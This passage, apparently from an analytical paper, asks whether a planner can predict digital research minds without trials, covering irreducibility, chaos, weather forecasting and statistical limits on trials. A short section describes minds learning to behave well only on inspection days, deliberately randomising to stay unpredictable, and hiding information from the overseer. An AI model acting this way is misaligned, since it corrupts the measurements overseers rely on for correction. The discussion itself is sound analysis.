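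The theorem also describes what happens as n grows without limit, and Tabatabaei Ghomi shows why this matters with a population of bacteria. Each bacterium divides once per generation and none die. Over 20 generations, a program that adds the new bacteria one at a time needs 1,048,575 additions. One that doubles the total each generation needs 20 doublings, and one that computes 2²⁰ by repeated squaring needs about five multiplications. The doubling program is always faster than the counting program in the long run, but if it also does extra work in each generation, the counting program can be faster for the first ten generations or so. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a forecast for next year, which is what a planner wants. Even for an irreducible process, the fastest program for any single result is one that stores the answer and prints it.

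### Predictions that are good enough

Tabatabaei Ghomi's main objection is that irreducibility rules out prediction only by the highest possible standards, where predictions must cover every case, reach arbitrarily far ahead or be perfectly precise. Scientists never meet those standards. A forecast of a 60% chance of rain can be useful, and the best astronomical predictions still have errors. He considers several ways of making Wolfram's claim precise and finds the same limitation in each.

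One version of the argument relies on the halting problem. No single algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop, and Rice's theorem extends this to nearly every question about what programs compute. But an algorithm could still give correct answers for a large class of programs, and that class might contain all the minds the planner is considering.

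Another version equates irreducible processes with NP-hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of towns. Nobody knows a method for solving these problems exactly that stays fast as they grow. But programmers have fast methods for finding good routes, and according to a study that Tabatabaei Ghomi cites, even an amoeba can find approximate solutions to such problems in time proportional to their size.

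Wolfram accepts part of this. He says that every irreducible process contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that take limited effort to work out, and that science mostly studies these. Rule 30 has one that is easy to check by hand. Every row from row 2 onwards starts 110, because its third cell depends on the first three cells of the row above, which are always 110 or 111, and Rule 30 turns both into 0. So row one million also starts 110, although nobody knows a quick way to find its middle cell.

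Tabatabaei Ghomi's argument is sound, but it shows only that irreducibility doesn't guarantee unpredictability. A useful approximate prediction may exist for an irreducible process without anyone having found it. To predict whether version B will find more battery materials than version A, the planner needs a pocket of reducibility that covers that particular question.

### Coarse-graining

Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006) made the most systematic search for such pockets in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and replaced each block with a single larger cell that has fewer possible states, which discards information. They then looked for a rule that predicts the larger cells without the discarded information. Such a rule exists only if blocks that look the same after the simplification always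 lead to blocks that look the same. They required the rule to hold exactly, from every starting row.

They found a simplification of this kind for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. One of these is Rule 146, which produces patterns that look random. If one groups its cells in threes and calls a group black only when all three cells are black, the groups follow Rule 128, under which black regions shrink at a steady rate until they vanish, so one can predict them without a simulation. This grouping discards all detail less than three cells wide. Changing such a detail in the starting row of Rule 146 can cause differences that spread without limit, but the coarse picture stays the same.

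Rule 184, a simple model of traffic, shows that the lost detail may not matter. Each black cell is a car, which moves one place to the right if that place is empty. If the cells are grouped in pairs, each pair is an empty, half-full or full stretch of road, and a rule for these three states correctly predicts where the jams will be. The rule doesn't predict which half of a pair each car is in, but few traffic planners would need that information.

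Many of the 240 successes achieve little, because the simplified rules are about as complicated as the originals. The 16 failures are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right or black and white exchanged. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that they only lacked the computing power to find simplifications for these, since the number of possibilities grows extremely fast with block size.

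Rule 110, the only elementary rule known to be universal, can be simplified in two ways. The first merges a few blocks whose differences have no long-run effect. With blocks of six cells, this reduces 64 possible states to 63, and with blocks of twelve it removes 1,131 of 4,096. The simplified automaton is still as hard to predict as the original. The second reduces Rule 110 to Rule 0, which turns every cell white after one step. This works because Rule 110 can never produce certain sequences of five cells. If one such sequence is labelled black and every other sequence white, black can appear only in the starting row. The resulting prediction is always correct, but it is only that a certain sequence will not appear after the starting row.

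Tabatabaei Ghomi cites the reduction of Rule 110 to Rule 0 as evidence that irreducibility disappears in a coarser view, but the reduction predicts so little that it is weak evidence. A better example is Albert and Culik's universal automaton with 14 states. Israeli and Goldenfeld reduced it to an automaton with four states in which every cell keeps its state. The reduced version correctly shows three kinds of structure that persist in the original and omits the rest. However, Albert and Culik had left part of the rule unspecified, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled in the gaps in a way that made the reduction possible.

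Israeli and Goldenfeld also give a reason to expect more simplicity on large scales. Using blocks of two cells, they could simplify about a third of the elementary rules, but only about one in 16 million randomly chosen four-state automata allows a comparable simplification. The blocks' behaviour is far from random because a short rule generates it. They conjecture that almost any automaton allows some simplification if the blocks are large enough. Their numerical evidence supports this, although some of it counts trivial cases such as reduction to Rule 0.

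In *Mastering Uncertainty*, Sornette (2025) calls Wolfram's message misleading for similar reasons. The molecules of air in a room move chaotically, but their pressure, volume and temperature obey the simple law pV = nRT. He thinks systems seem irreducible when we haven't identified the right variables. That goes too far, since the gas law can't predict where a given molecule will be in an hour. But his argument is a good reason not to conclude, from the complexity of minds alone, that a planner can't predict anything useful about them.

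For the research minds, the planner needs something like the number of materials that a million copies of B will find in a year, not which experiment a particular copy will run next March. Such a total might behave like the pressure of a gas, with individual surprises averaging out. But the copies could all have the same blind spot, and averaging wouldn't remove that error. Nobody yet knows which large-scale variables would describe a society of digital minds the way pressure and temperature describe a gas.

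### How good is the approximation?

A related reply is that some problems are hard to solve exactly but easy to solve well. Genewein and colleagues give the example of chess. Provably perfect play would require searching more positions than even a very advanced computer could examine, so no superintelligence will play perfect chess. This hardly matters, because programs using rules of thumb play extremely well with a tiny fraction of the computation. Hardness results would limit a superintelligence in practice only on problems that have no good approximate solutions, and theorists know much less about which problems those are.

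They add a complication that partly restores the case for trials. For many problems of interest, working out how good an approximation is and how much computation it needs may itself be computationally irreducible. In that case, one has to find the approximations and run them. They model this with data compression. A string of data may have a short program that reproduces it exactly and several shorter ones that reproduce it with some errors. The only general way to find out how many of these shorter programs exist, and how good they are, is to run all the programs in order of length.

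Developers of AI systems already rely on approximations checked by experiment. For example, a scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to the measured performance of smaller models to predict how well a larger one will perform. Genewein and colleagues report that such curves have worked remarkably well within a single family of models but have failed in some other settings. They recommend starting from experiments and using theory as a supplement.

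This gives premise 4 of the argument for selection limited support, because the planner has to test only its method of prediction, and one tested method can serve for many variants. If a formula correctly ranked the last forty pairs of research minds, the planner may use it to reject a thousand new designs without building any of them. The planner still has to assume that the new designs resemble the old ones closely enough, so it would be wise to run a few of them now and then as a check.

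### Running a process and running it in the world

If version B really is irreducible and no approximation is good enough, someone has to go through its steps. But as Tabatabaei Ghomi notes in discussing the philosopher Mark Bedau, one can follow the steps in the system itself, in a physical replica or in a computer simulation. Irreducibility sets a minimum number of steps but doesn't determine where they take place.

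This makes a large difference for digital minds. Version B is a program, so the planner knows its rules and starting state exactly, and a copy on an isolated machine performs the same computation as any other copy given the same inputs. The copy can also run faster. Zwirn and Delahaye's definition counts steps rather than seconds because a modern computer finishes a program sooner than an old one. On hardware a hundred times as fast as everyone else's, a year of B's life would take less than four days, so the planner would have the result well before any copy in ordinary use reached it.

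Rehearsal has practical limits. If the process is truly sequential, adding processors doesn't speed it up, so the planner needs faster ones. If the whole civilization already runs on the fastest hardware available, no rehearsal can get ahead of it, although a singleton could keep the best machines for trials or run everyone else more slowly. A faithful rehearsal of a society of a million minds takes about as much computing as the society itself, so the planner could fully rehearse only a few of its options. If the minds are conscious, a rehearsal also creates conscious beings whose lives are as real as any others.

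The bigger difficulty is simulating B's surroundings. A research mind that looks for battery materials has to test its ideas in a laboratory, so a simulated copy needs a simulated laboratory. Genewein and colleagues call the need to check new ideas against physical reality the "Embodied Bottleneck". They think some systems, such as new organisms and complex weather, cannot be simulated precisely over long periods. The planner would also usually not know the exact starting state of anything outside the computer.

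So a trial in the world is necessary when B's performance depends on things the planner cannot simulate well enough. Irreducibility alone doesn't make it necessary. The planner could test a mind that proves theorems entirely inside a computer and learn everything a trial in the world would have shown. With the battery researcher, the planner might test B's reasoning in simulation and then use a real laboratory only for the materials B recommends.

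### What predictable designs give up

A designer can also avoid the problem by building only things that are easy to predict. The formula x = A cos(ωt) gives the position of an ideal pendulum at any time, while predicting a ball in a pinball machine seems to require following every bounce. An engineer who wants to measure time can choose the pendulum. Wolfram says that much existing technology was built around such reducible phenomena. A cautious singleton could likewise allow only minds whose behaviour its engineers can work out beforehand.

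The policy may have serious drawbacks. Wolfram argues in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* that training a neural network rarely produces an orderly mechanism. Training seems to pick out some complicated computation that happens to give the right results, and he thinks biological evolution works the same way. In his view, irreducibility makes this possible because it provides an enormous variety of behaviour, some of which will be useful, and so many routes to success that the process seldom gets stuck.

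Wolfram illustrates this with cellular automata whose cells have three colours. The goal is a rule whose pattern, starting from a single cell, survives for exactly 40 steps and then dies out. Each rule lists 27 outcomes, so there are about 7.6 trillion possible rules. His program starts from a rule that does nothing, changes one outcome at random, and discards the change if it moves the pattern's lifetime further from 40. After enough changes, the lifetime reaches 40. Different runs find very different solutions, and none has the kind of mechanism an engineer would build.

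This shows that simple selection can find irregular solutions, but not that they are better. In another experiment in the same essay, however, each cell follows one of two rules depending on its position and the time, and the aim is a pattern that lasts exactly 50 steps. Wolfram finds it easy to construct a simple solution by putting a single instance of the second rule in the right place. Random changes normally miss this solution and find a more complicated one. Here the designer loses nothing by understanding the design, and the result is much easier to check.

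Wolfram's own discoveries are better evidence that something is lost. In the early 1990s he wondered what the simplest universal Turing machine might be. The simplest known at the time had seven states and four colours. He searched the possibilities by computer and found a machine with two states and three colours, and a 2007 proof showed that it is universal. In 2000 he looked for the shortest axiom from which all of ordinary logic follows. The simplest axiom system known until then used nine operations, and he found a single axiom with six. He says he could never have constructed either result himself.

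In these two cases, a computer search through candidates found something simpler than designers had managed in decades. The search used no physical trials or competition between self-copying programs, and the final check was a mathematical proof. This fits the milder readings of the argument for selection, on which a planner has to generate and test candidates, but gives no support to the reading that requires open competition.

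It is harder to say how much a ban on unpredictable minds would reduce performance. Genewein and colleagues argue that strong built-in assumptions usually limit how good a system can become, and that extra computing power cannot remove the limit. Requiring that engineers be able to predict a mind's behaviour would be a very strong assumption. If Wolfram is right about machine learning, this requirement might exclude most of today's neural networks. It would also exclude some minds for no good reason, such as research minds, whose discoveries are informative only if engineers could not have worked them out in advance.

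But the planner may not need to predict everything about a mind. It could fix how much computing each copy of B may use and which machines it can reach, and keep those parts of the system simple enough to analyse, while leaving the research unpredictable. The engineers could then work out B's largest possible electricity bill before switching it on, but they would still have to run it to learn which materials it finds.

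## Chaos and the horizon of prediction

A process is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. A forecaster with the right rules and unlimited computing power will still go wrong after a while, because no measurement of the physical world is exact and the initial error keeps growing. Knowing the starting state exactly would remove this problem, but not the problem of irreducibility.

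### How errors grow

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) illustrates this with a rule that anyone can try on a pocket calculator: square the current number and subtract 1.9. Starting from 0.5, the rule gives −1.65, then 0.8225, and so on, without ever leaving the range from −2 to 2. Suppose the true starting value is 0.500 and a forecaster measures it as 0.501. The forecaster then applies exactly the right rule:

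| Step | True value | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.001 |
| 3 | −1.223 | −1.229 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 1.119 | 1.156 | 0.037 |
| 9 | 0.292 | 0.602 | 0.310 |
| 11 | 1.394 | 0.465 | 0.929 |

By step 11 the error is more than 900 times its original size and the forecast is useless.

A short formula gives the time at which this happens. Let δ be the error in the first measurement and Δ the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful. While the error is small, its size after time t is roughly δe^(λt), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the average rate at which errors grow. The forecast stops being useful at the time T when δe^(λT) = Δ. Dividing both sides by δ and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

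T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If errors double every day, λ is ln 2, or about 0.693 per day. Suppose a forecaster knows a storm's position to within a kilometre and needs to predict it to within 100 kilometres. The horizon is ln(100)/0.693, or 6.6 days. Instruments a thousand times more precise, which locate the storm to within a metre, extend the horizon by ln(1,000)/0.693, or about ten days, to 16.6 days. Extending it by another ten days would require locating the storm to within a millimetre.

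The calculator rule behaves the same way. With one step per second and a starting error of 10⁻¹⁰, *Limits of the Technological Singularity* finds a horizon of 49 seconds, and making the error a million times smaller extends it only to 74. Even measuring to the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, would only roughly triple the original horizon. The paper concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning. This conclusion is too strong, because the formula covers only chaotic quantities and a small lead can be very valuable. The paper notes that a machine able to predict share prices five seconds ahead of its rivals could dominate trading.

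### Pinball and superintelligence

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates the prediction horizon for an idealized pinball table. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, separated by gaps L of at least 5 cm. If the ball's path is off by a small distance d, it hits the disk at a point where the curved surface faces a direction that differs by an angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles this angle, so the error is at least 2Ld/R when the ball reaches the next disk. With these measurements, the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

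An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, therefore reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disk, so the forecaster can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next disk. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, and he appeals to quantum mechanics to rule out knowing the starting position more precisely. By a rough calculation, quantum uncertainty alone would allow much greater precision for something as heavy as a steel ball. But this would add only about ten bounces, because the horizon grows with the logarithm of the precision.

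Heninger and Johnson (2023) generalize the point in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. A superintelligence might have little room to outdo humans at a task because the task is as easy as tic-tac-toe, or because it's too hard for anyone to do well. Long-range prediction of a chaotic system is a task of the second kind. AI Impacts, the research group that published both articles, describes such tasks as having a low skill ceiling.

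Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that the statistics of a simple chaotic system often remain predictable after the details no longer are. But the statistics of a non-stationary system change unpredictably, and a multistable system can settle into one of several patterns depending on how it starts. A society of a million research minds could be multistable if, for example, an early accident determined whether the minds shared their failed results or hid them. The planner might then be unable to predict even the total number of battery materials they would find.

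δ can be exactly zero for the minds themselves, though, because the planner can copy them perfectly. It can't copy their surroundings perfectly, and if a simulated laboratory differs slightly from the real one, the simulated B might be following a different line of research from the real B within days.

Chaos also limits what we can learn from a trial. Version B may beat version A in a month's trial because one early experiment happened to go well, and a rerun with a speck more dust in the furnace might reverse the result. A planner that copies the winner of a single trial may be copying a version that was only lucky, and open competition may favor such a version too.

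### How far ahead the weather is predictable

Weather is the chaotic system that forecasters have the most practice predicting. The traditional limit for predicting the weather on a particular day is about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated it from an early computer model of the atmosphere in which errors doubled every five days.

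Better models have changed the estimate surprisingly little. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), by Fuqing Zhang and colleagues, used two global models with grids as fine as 9 and 3 kilometres. According to Penn State, where Zhang was a professor, forecasts for the middle latitudes were then reliable for nine or ten days, and new technology might add four or five more. Zhang's group based that gain on a tenfold reduction in the starting error. By the horizon formula, if such a reduction adds five days, errors double about every day and a half.

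The true limit may be stricter than the formula suggests, since the formula allows any horizon T if δ is small enough. Small eddies in the air change faster than large ones, so errors in them also grow faster. Suppose that eliminating errors above a certain size buys one extra day, eliminating those half as large buys another half day, and so on. The gains then never add up to more than two days, even with perfect instruments. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) describes such a fixed horizon, which seems to exist however small the initial uncertainty is. Nobody has proved that it follows from the equations of fluid motion. *The real butterfly effect* (2014) calls this an open question, although it finds evidence for something close to it in simulations and real forecasts. The effect is also intermittent, and forecasters can often tell in advance when it will be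 strong by running many forecasts from slightly different starts and seeing how fast they separate.

Vonich and Hakim challenged the two-week limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning model that Google DeepMind trained on several decades of past weather. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, and compared each forecast with a reanalysis, a reconstruction of the weather from observations and a physical model. They calculated how to adjust each starting state to reduce the error, made the adjustment, and repeated the process many times over a gradually longer period.

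The adjusted starts cut the error on day ten by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. Extending the optimization to 32 days for 61 of the starting times produced forecasts that stayed useful by a common standard for 27.5 days. Their large-scale pressure patterns were still statistically better than those of the unadjusted forecasts at 33 days.

But the adjustments relied on observations made after each forecast began. To find a good start for a forecast from 1 March, Vonich and Hakim used the weather of the rest of March. They say that finding such starts in real time remains an open question. The existence of a good start doesn't contradict the horizon formula, because with the true starting state δ would be zero, and a perfect model would then forecast correctly for ever. Consistent with the formula, longer forecasts needed finer adjustments. After about two weeks, 32-bit numbers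 were no longer precise enough, and Vonich and Hakim had to switch to 64-bit ones.

At most, the result casts doubt on the stricter claim that no starting state could lead to a good forecast beyond a fixed horizon. Vonich and Hakim suggest that errors in small eddies may affect large weather patterns only weakly. That follows only if their adjustments brought the starting states closer to the real atmosphere, and there is reason to doubt that they mostly did. When they gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, a different machine-learning model, the error on day four fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Some of the adjustment evidently compensated for GraphCast's mistakes. Voosen (2025) reports similar caution from other experts in a news article for *Science*.

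*The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) interprets the result more favourably, as showing that the two-week limit applies only to the whole state of the atmosphere and that some slower part is predictable for longer. That may be true, but a starting state chosen with hindsight doesn't show which part a forecaster could have predicted beforehand.

### What the follow-ups found

The most damaging follow-up is *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, by the same two scientists (Vonich and Hakim, 2026). They left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 starting times. Over ten days this reduced the forecast error by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got by adjusting the starting state. With only 1,536 adjustable numbers, in a model that has tens of millions, they cut the error on day ten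 by 71%.

Quite different corrections can reproduce a known outcome, so a good fit doesn't show which of them is true. When the researchers allowed a new correction to the model for each day, the error fell by 87%, but they became less confident that they were fitting anything real. They now say they are less certain that the 30-day forecasts reflect a longer limit on prediction in the atmosphere itself.

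They also tried to separate the two kinds of correction by accepting a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The accepted changes alone reduced GraphCast's error by 31% and Pangu-Weather's by 21%. Some of the original improvement therefore probably came from a better starting state, though the two models could share mistakes.

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) explain why machine-learning models are weak evidence about the limit. Tiny errors in these models lack the very fast early growth seen in detailed physical simulations, which the researchers attribute to training data that leave out small and fast motions. They compared four versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the one-hour version did so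 for only 2.0 days, with errors that grew much more like those in a physical simulation. The one-hour version also takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, which gives its own mistakes more chances to build up.

A cleaner test used the Lorenz 96 system, a set of equations in which a few slow variables interact with many fast ones. A network given only the slow variables, at wide intervals, predicted them about seven times more accurately than one given everything. Errors in its version of the slow variables grew at about an eighth of the true rate. This supports coarse-graining, because a forecaster who leaves out the right details may get a smaller effective λ, which better instruments could not provide. It also means that the slow growth of errors in GraphCast is weak evidence of how fast they grow in the atmosphere.

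### Control in place of prediction

People who doubt that chaos would hold back a superintelligence often reply that an agent can get what it wants from a chaotic system without predicting it. The agent can avoid the chaotic part, suppress the chaos, or keep correcting the system's course. Heninger notes that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic part. They catch the ball on a flipper, then aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, so the ball spends little time among the disks. A pendulum made of two jointed rods swings chaotically if left alone, but rapid vibration can suppress the chaos and hold the pendulum upright.

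The horizon formula shows why steering works. Suppose a controller measures a system at intervals of τ and pushes it back on course each time. The error grows only to about δe^(λτ) between corrections, so the controller can keep it below Δ indefinitely if τ is shorter than T. If errors double daily and the horizon is a week, the controller can hold the system on course by measuring and correcting it every few days. It needs instruments, enough force to make the corrections, and an understanding of what a push will do over the next few days, but not a forecast for next year.

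The same people add that if chaos implied that a superintelligence must be weak, it would also imply that humans cannot plan successfully. Humans do plan successfully in a world full of chaotic systems, because much of that world is regular. To show that a superintelligence could do little better, one would have to show that humans have already found most of the regularities, and nobody has done that.

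This reply refutes the claim that chaos makes a powerful agent helpless. It is less useful to a planner choosing between designs, because a controller has to know which state it wants. An engineer who vibrates a pendulum already knows that it should stand upright. The singleton doesn't know whether its research minds should be more persistent, and it can't find out by steering. It can keep a society of version A stable for a million years without learning whether version B would have been better.

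### When the system contains other minds

Unlike a pendulum, a mind might try to work out when the next push is coming. If the singleton inspects its research minds on the first of each month, some of them may learn to behave well on that day, and the measurements it needs for steering will then be wrong. A mind can also make itself unpredictable on purpose. If it chooses between two laboratories by tossing a fair coin, no predictor without access to the coin can guess its choice correctly more than half the time.

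Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos may protect people in this way even if people do nothing to bring it about. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, although it isn't known whether this makes the behaviour of a whole brain unpredictable. If it does, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people, because precise manipulation depends on knowing how someone will respond. Digital minds would have less protection, because the singleton could pause a mind, copy it and try a hundred messages on the copies before choosing one for the original.

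Prediction also matters less when the controller can remove options. A prison guard doesn't have to know which door a prisoner will try if all of them are locked. Some forms of control work better on minds than on pendulums. A law about which side of the road to drive on makes that choice predictable for millions of drivers, because each of them wants to do what the others do. The singleton could do much the same with minds that share its aims, or at least want to avoid conflict. It would have to rely more on removing options to control minds that oppose it.

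### Forecasting a society from inside it

A singleton that forecasts its own society is part of what it forecasts, which limits its predictions even if its measurements are perfect. Suppose the singleton must announce whether a committee will choose version A or version B, and the committee has resolved to choose whichever one the singleton doesn't name. Either announcement will be false, and neither greater intelligence nor perfect knowledge of every committee member would change that.

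This proves that no predictor can announce correct answers to every question about a world that can react to its announcements. It doesn't prove that the unanswerable questions are important or that there are many of them. The singleton could get the committee's choice right by writing its prediction down and keeping it secret.

Even a public forecast can come true if people's response varies gradually with the forecast. Suppose the singleton forecasts what percentage of minds will apply to move to a new data centre, and a higher forecast deters more of them because they expect crowding. If a forecast of x% leads (80 − x/2)% to apply, then a forecast of 80% leads only 40% to apply, and a forecast of 40% leads 60% to apply. But a forecast of 53⅓% comes true. A singleton that knew how the minds respond could find this number and publish it.

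Most of a planner's questions also have the form "what will happen if we adopt B?" The singleton can try to answer this without predicting its own decision, because B is given, but it must still predict how the minds will react to being governed by a singleton that makes such forecasts. If they know that a forecast of disloyalty leads to deletion, they have a reason to hide whatever the forecast depends on.

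In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) argues that a reasoning machine can't in general calculate its own prediction horizon. The proof is only a sketch and relies partly on the halting problem, and the claim is that no single method works in every chaotic environment. A singleton needs the horizon for just one society, and can estimate it as weather forecasters do, by comparing old forecasts with what happened. But a record from a society of version A might be a poor guide once the singleton has replaced A with B.

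## The fewest trials any learner can manage

Telling a better variant from a worse one takes a minimum number of trials because the result of each trial is partly luck, and more computing power doesn't lower that minimum. If forty results fit "A is better" about as well as "B is better", even a planner that reasons perfectly from them will be close to guessing.

### Telling two versions apart

Suppose a trial gives a research mind one month to find a usable battery material, and it either succeeds or fails. Versions A and B succeed at different rates, and the planner knows neither. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, offers statisticians a rule short enough to memorize. Each version needs about

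n = 16p(1 − p)/Δ²

trials, where Δ is the difference between the two success rates and p is their average. With that many trials, the planner has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size Δ. If the versions are equally good, it has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that they differ.

If A succeeds 50% of the time and B 60%, the rule gives 16 × 0.55 × 0.45/0.01, or 396 trials of each. If B succeeds only 51% of the time, it gives about 40,000 of each. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of trials.

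Lehr's coefficient of 16 comes from the size of chance variation. The measured difference between the two rates has a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n). The planner treats a difference as real if it exceeds two standard errors, which chance alone produces about one time in twenty. A real difference must be another 0.84 standard errors larger to pass that threshold 80% of the time. Setting Δ equal to 2.84 standard errors and solving for n gives a coefficient of 2 × 2.84², or about 16. Stricter standards raise the number of trials needed. With a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 95% chance of detection, the coefficient rises to 36, and telling 50% from 60% takes 891 trials for each rate.

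All of this assumes independent trials. The singleton could run 40,000 copies of each version at once and have its results in a month, but copies of B start out identical and may all be misled by the same faulty measurement. If the correlation between any two copies' results is 0.01, a million copies provide no more information than about 100 independent trials. Adding more copies provides almost no further information, so the planner has to vary the problems and the laboratories.

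### The cost of exploring

A planner often has to learn while the work is going on. If the singleton gives each month's work to either A or B, it loses something every month it picks the worse version. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after an imaginary slot machine with several arms that pay out at different, unknown rates.

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved a lower limit on this cost. Let μⱼ be the success rate of version j and μ* the rate of the best version. The regret Rₙ is the number of successes that the planner can expect to lose over n months by not using the best version from the start. The theorem covers every rule for choosing versions that learns well whatever the rates turn out to be, in the sense that Rₙ eventually grows more slowly than any power of n, even n^0.01. For any such rule, as n grows, Rₙ/ln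 n cannot settle below

Σ (μ* − μⱼ)/Iⱼ

where the sum runs over every version worse than the best. Iⱼ is the evidence that an average trial of version j provides that j is not the best. For trials that either succeed or fail,

Iⱼ = μⱼ ln(μⱼ/μ*) + (1 − μⱼ) ln((1 − μⱼ)/(1 − μ*))

With rates of 50% and 60%, I is about 0.0204, so the planner must use the worse version about ln n/0.0204 times in n months. Over a million months this is 677 times, which loses 68 successes out of 600,000. Over a billion months it is about 1,000 times, which loses about 100. The formula is exact only in the limit of large n. With rates of 50% and 51%, it gives an impossible 46,000 uses of the worse version in the first 10,000 months.

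The bound exists because a planner that stops using A can't rule out that A's poor record was bad luck and that A really succeeds 70% of the time. A rule that didn't allow for this would do very badly in the worlds where it is true, so a rule that does well in every world has to keep returning to A forever, though less and less often. Each tenfold increase in n requires only about 113 more uses of the worse version, and none of them requires a new variant, so the bound gives less support than it seems to for the stronger reading of the argument for selection, on which the planner must never stop testing.

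Kulkarni and Lugosi (1997) proved a companion result for a fixed number of trials, n. For any rule and any n, there is a pair of versions for which the rule does hardly better than tossing a coin each month. One way to construct such a pair is to make the two rates so close that n trials can't show which is higher, though each wrong choice then makes very little difference.

Some kinds of prior knowledge let a planner stop exploring. Suppose the planner knows that one version succeeds 60% of the time and the other 50%, but not which is which. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013) describe a simple rule whose regret never exceeds Δ + 16/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the two success rates. In this example, that is about 160 lost successes, however long the rule runs. Once trials have identified the 50% version, the planner has no reason to return to it. The planner still needs some trials,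 since Bubeck and colleagues show that even with this knowledge the regret must reach at least about 1/Δ.

### What a forecast is worth in trials

The number of trials a forecast can replace is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the planner knows from long use that A succeeds 50% of the time. The engineers think that B, a version of A with a change to its memory, will succeed 60% of the time. If they are wrong, the change has no effect. Each success by B multiplies the odds that the engineers are right by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each failure multiplies them by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8.

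Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a success adds 0.182 and a failure subtracts 0.223. If the engineers are right, an average trial therefore adds 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223, or about 0.02. No analysis can extract more than this from the results. To go from even odds to 99:1, the planner needs a total of ln 99, or about 4.6, which takes about 230 trials. If a model gives odds of 10:1 before any trials, the planner starts with ln 10, or about 2.3, which is about half the total.

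| Odds before any trials | Trials to reach 99:1 if B's rate is 60% | Trials to reach 99:1 if B's rate is 51% |
|---|---|---|
| 10:1 for B | 115 | 11,500 |
| Even | 230 | 23,000 |
| 10:1 against B | 340 | 34,500 |

These totals are lower than Lehr's because the planner is given A's rate, considers only two possible rates for B, and stops as soon as the odds reach 99:1.

A tenfold improvement in the odds saves about 115 trials when the difference is ten percentage points, and about 11,500 when it is one point. Foresight therefore saves the most trials when improvements are small, although these are probably also the hardest to foresee. The number of extra trials needed after a confident mistake grows in the same proportion, as the last row shows.

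Confidence in the model also has to come from data. A model that warrants odds of 10:1 is right ten times out of eleven. The planner needs about a dozen checked forecasts to establish, at odds of 99:1, that the model is this accurate rather than no better than a coin toss. If each check takes 230 trials, the total is about 2,700. The model then saves about 115 trials on each new variant, so after 24 variants it has saved more trials than the checks used. Showing that the model warrants 10:1 rather than 5:1 takes well over a hundred checked forecasts. Even then, the planner is assuming that new variants resemble the old ones.

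### Data from somewhere else

Much of a planner's data will come from simulations or earlier versions, and may not match what B will do in the world. Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, studied how much such data can help. One of their examples is a company that is launching a product in Singapore and has past sales figures from the United States.

If the old data and the new situation match perfectly, each earlier trial replaces roughly one new one. If the planner doesn't know how much they differ, the old data can't safely replace any new trials. Cheung and Lyu prove this with two worlds that produce the same old data. For the research minds, this would mean that A does better than B in the simulator in both worlds. In reality, A is slightly better in the first world and B is slightly better in the second. A planner that saves trials by trusting the simulator in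 the first world will use B too rarely to notice if it is actually in the second world. Even unlimited simulated runs wouldn't help, because they would look the same in both.

Simulated runs can replace real trials in some cases if the planner knows a limit on the mismatch. Suppose the planner knows that the simulator's success rate for any version is within two percentage points of the real one. If unlimited simulated runs give 50% for A and 60% for B, the real difference is at least six points, and the planner can choose B without a single real trial. If they give 50% and 51%, A might still be better, and the planner needs real trials. Cheung and Lyu's method handles the cases in between. It makes two optimistic estimates of each version's success rate, one from new trials alone and one from all the data with an allowance for the mismatch, and uses the lower. But someone must already have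 compared the simulator with real laboratories to establish the two-point limit.

AI judges are another substitute for real results. Developers often ask one language model to grade another's answers, then correct for the judge's errors using a smaller set of answers that people have labelled. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) concludes that when the model under test may be as good as its judge, the judge's verdicts can at best halve the number of labels needed. The savings measured in practice were even smaller. A planner that asks version A to grade the work of a possibly better successor should expect similar limits.

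### Better experiments

The planner can also get more information from each trial, for example by giving both versions the same problems. Suppose B solves every problem that A solves, plus another 10% of the problems. Lehr's rule for paired comparisons uses the variation in the difference between the two results, which is much smaller here because hard problems are hard for both versions. The planner then needs only about 72 problems, with both versions attempting each, instead of 396 trials per version. If the versions have different strengths, and B alone solves 20% of the problems while A alone solves 10%, the number rises to about 230. This method suits digital minds because the planner can start both versions from the same state and give them identical information.

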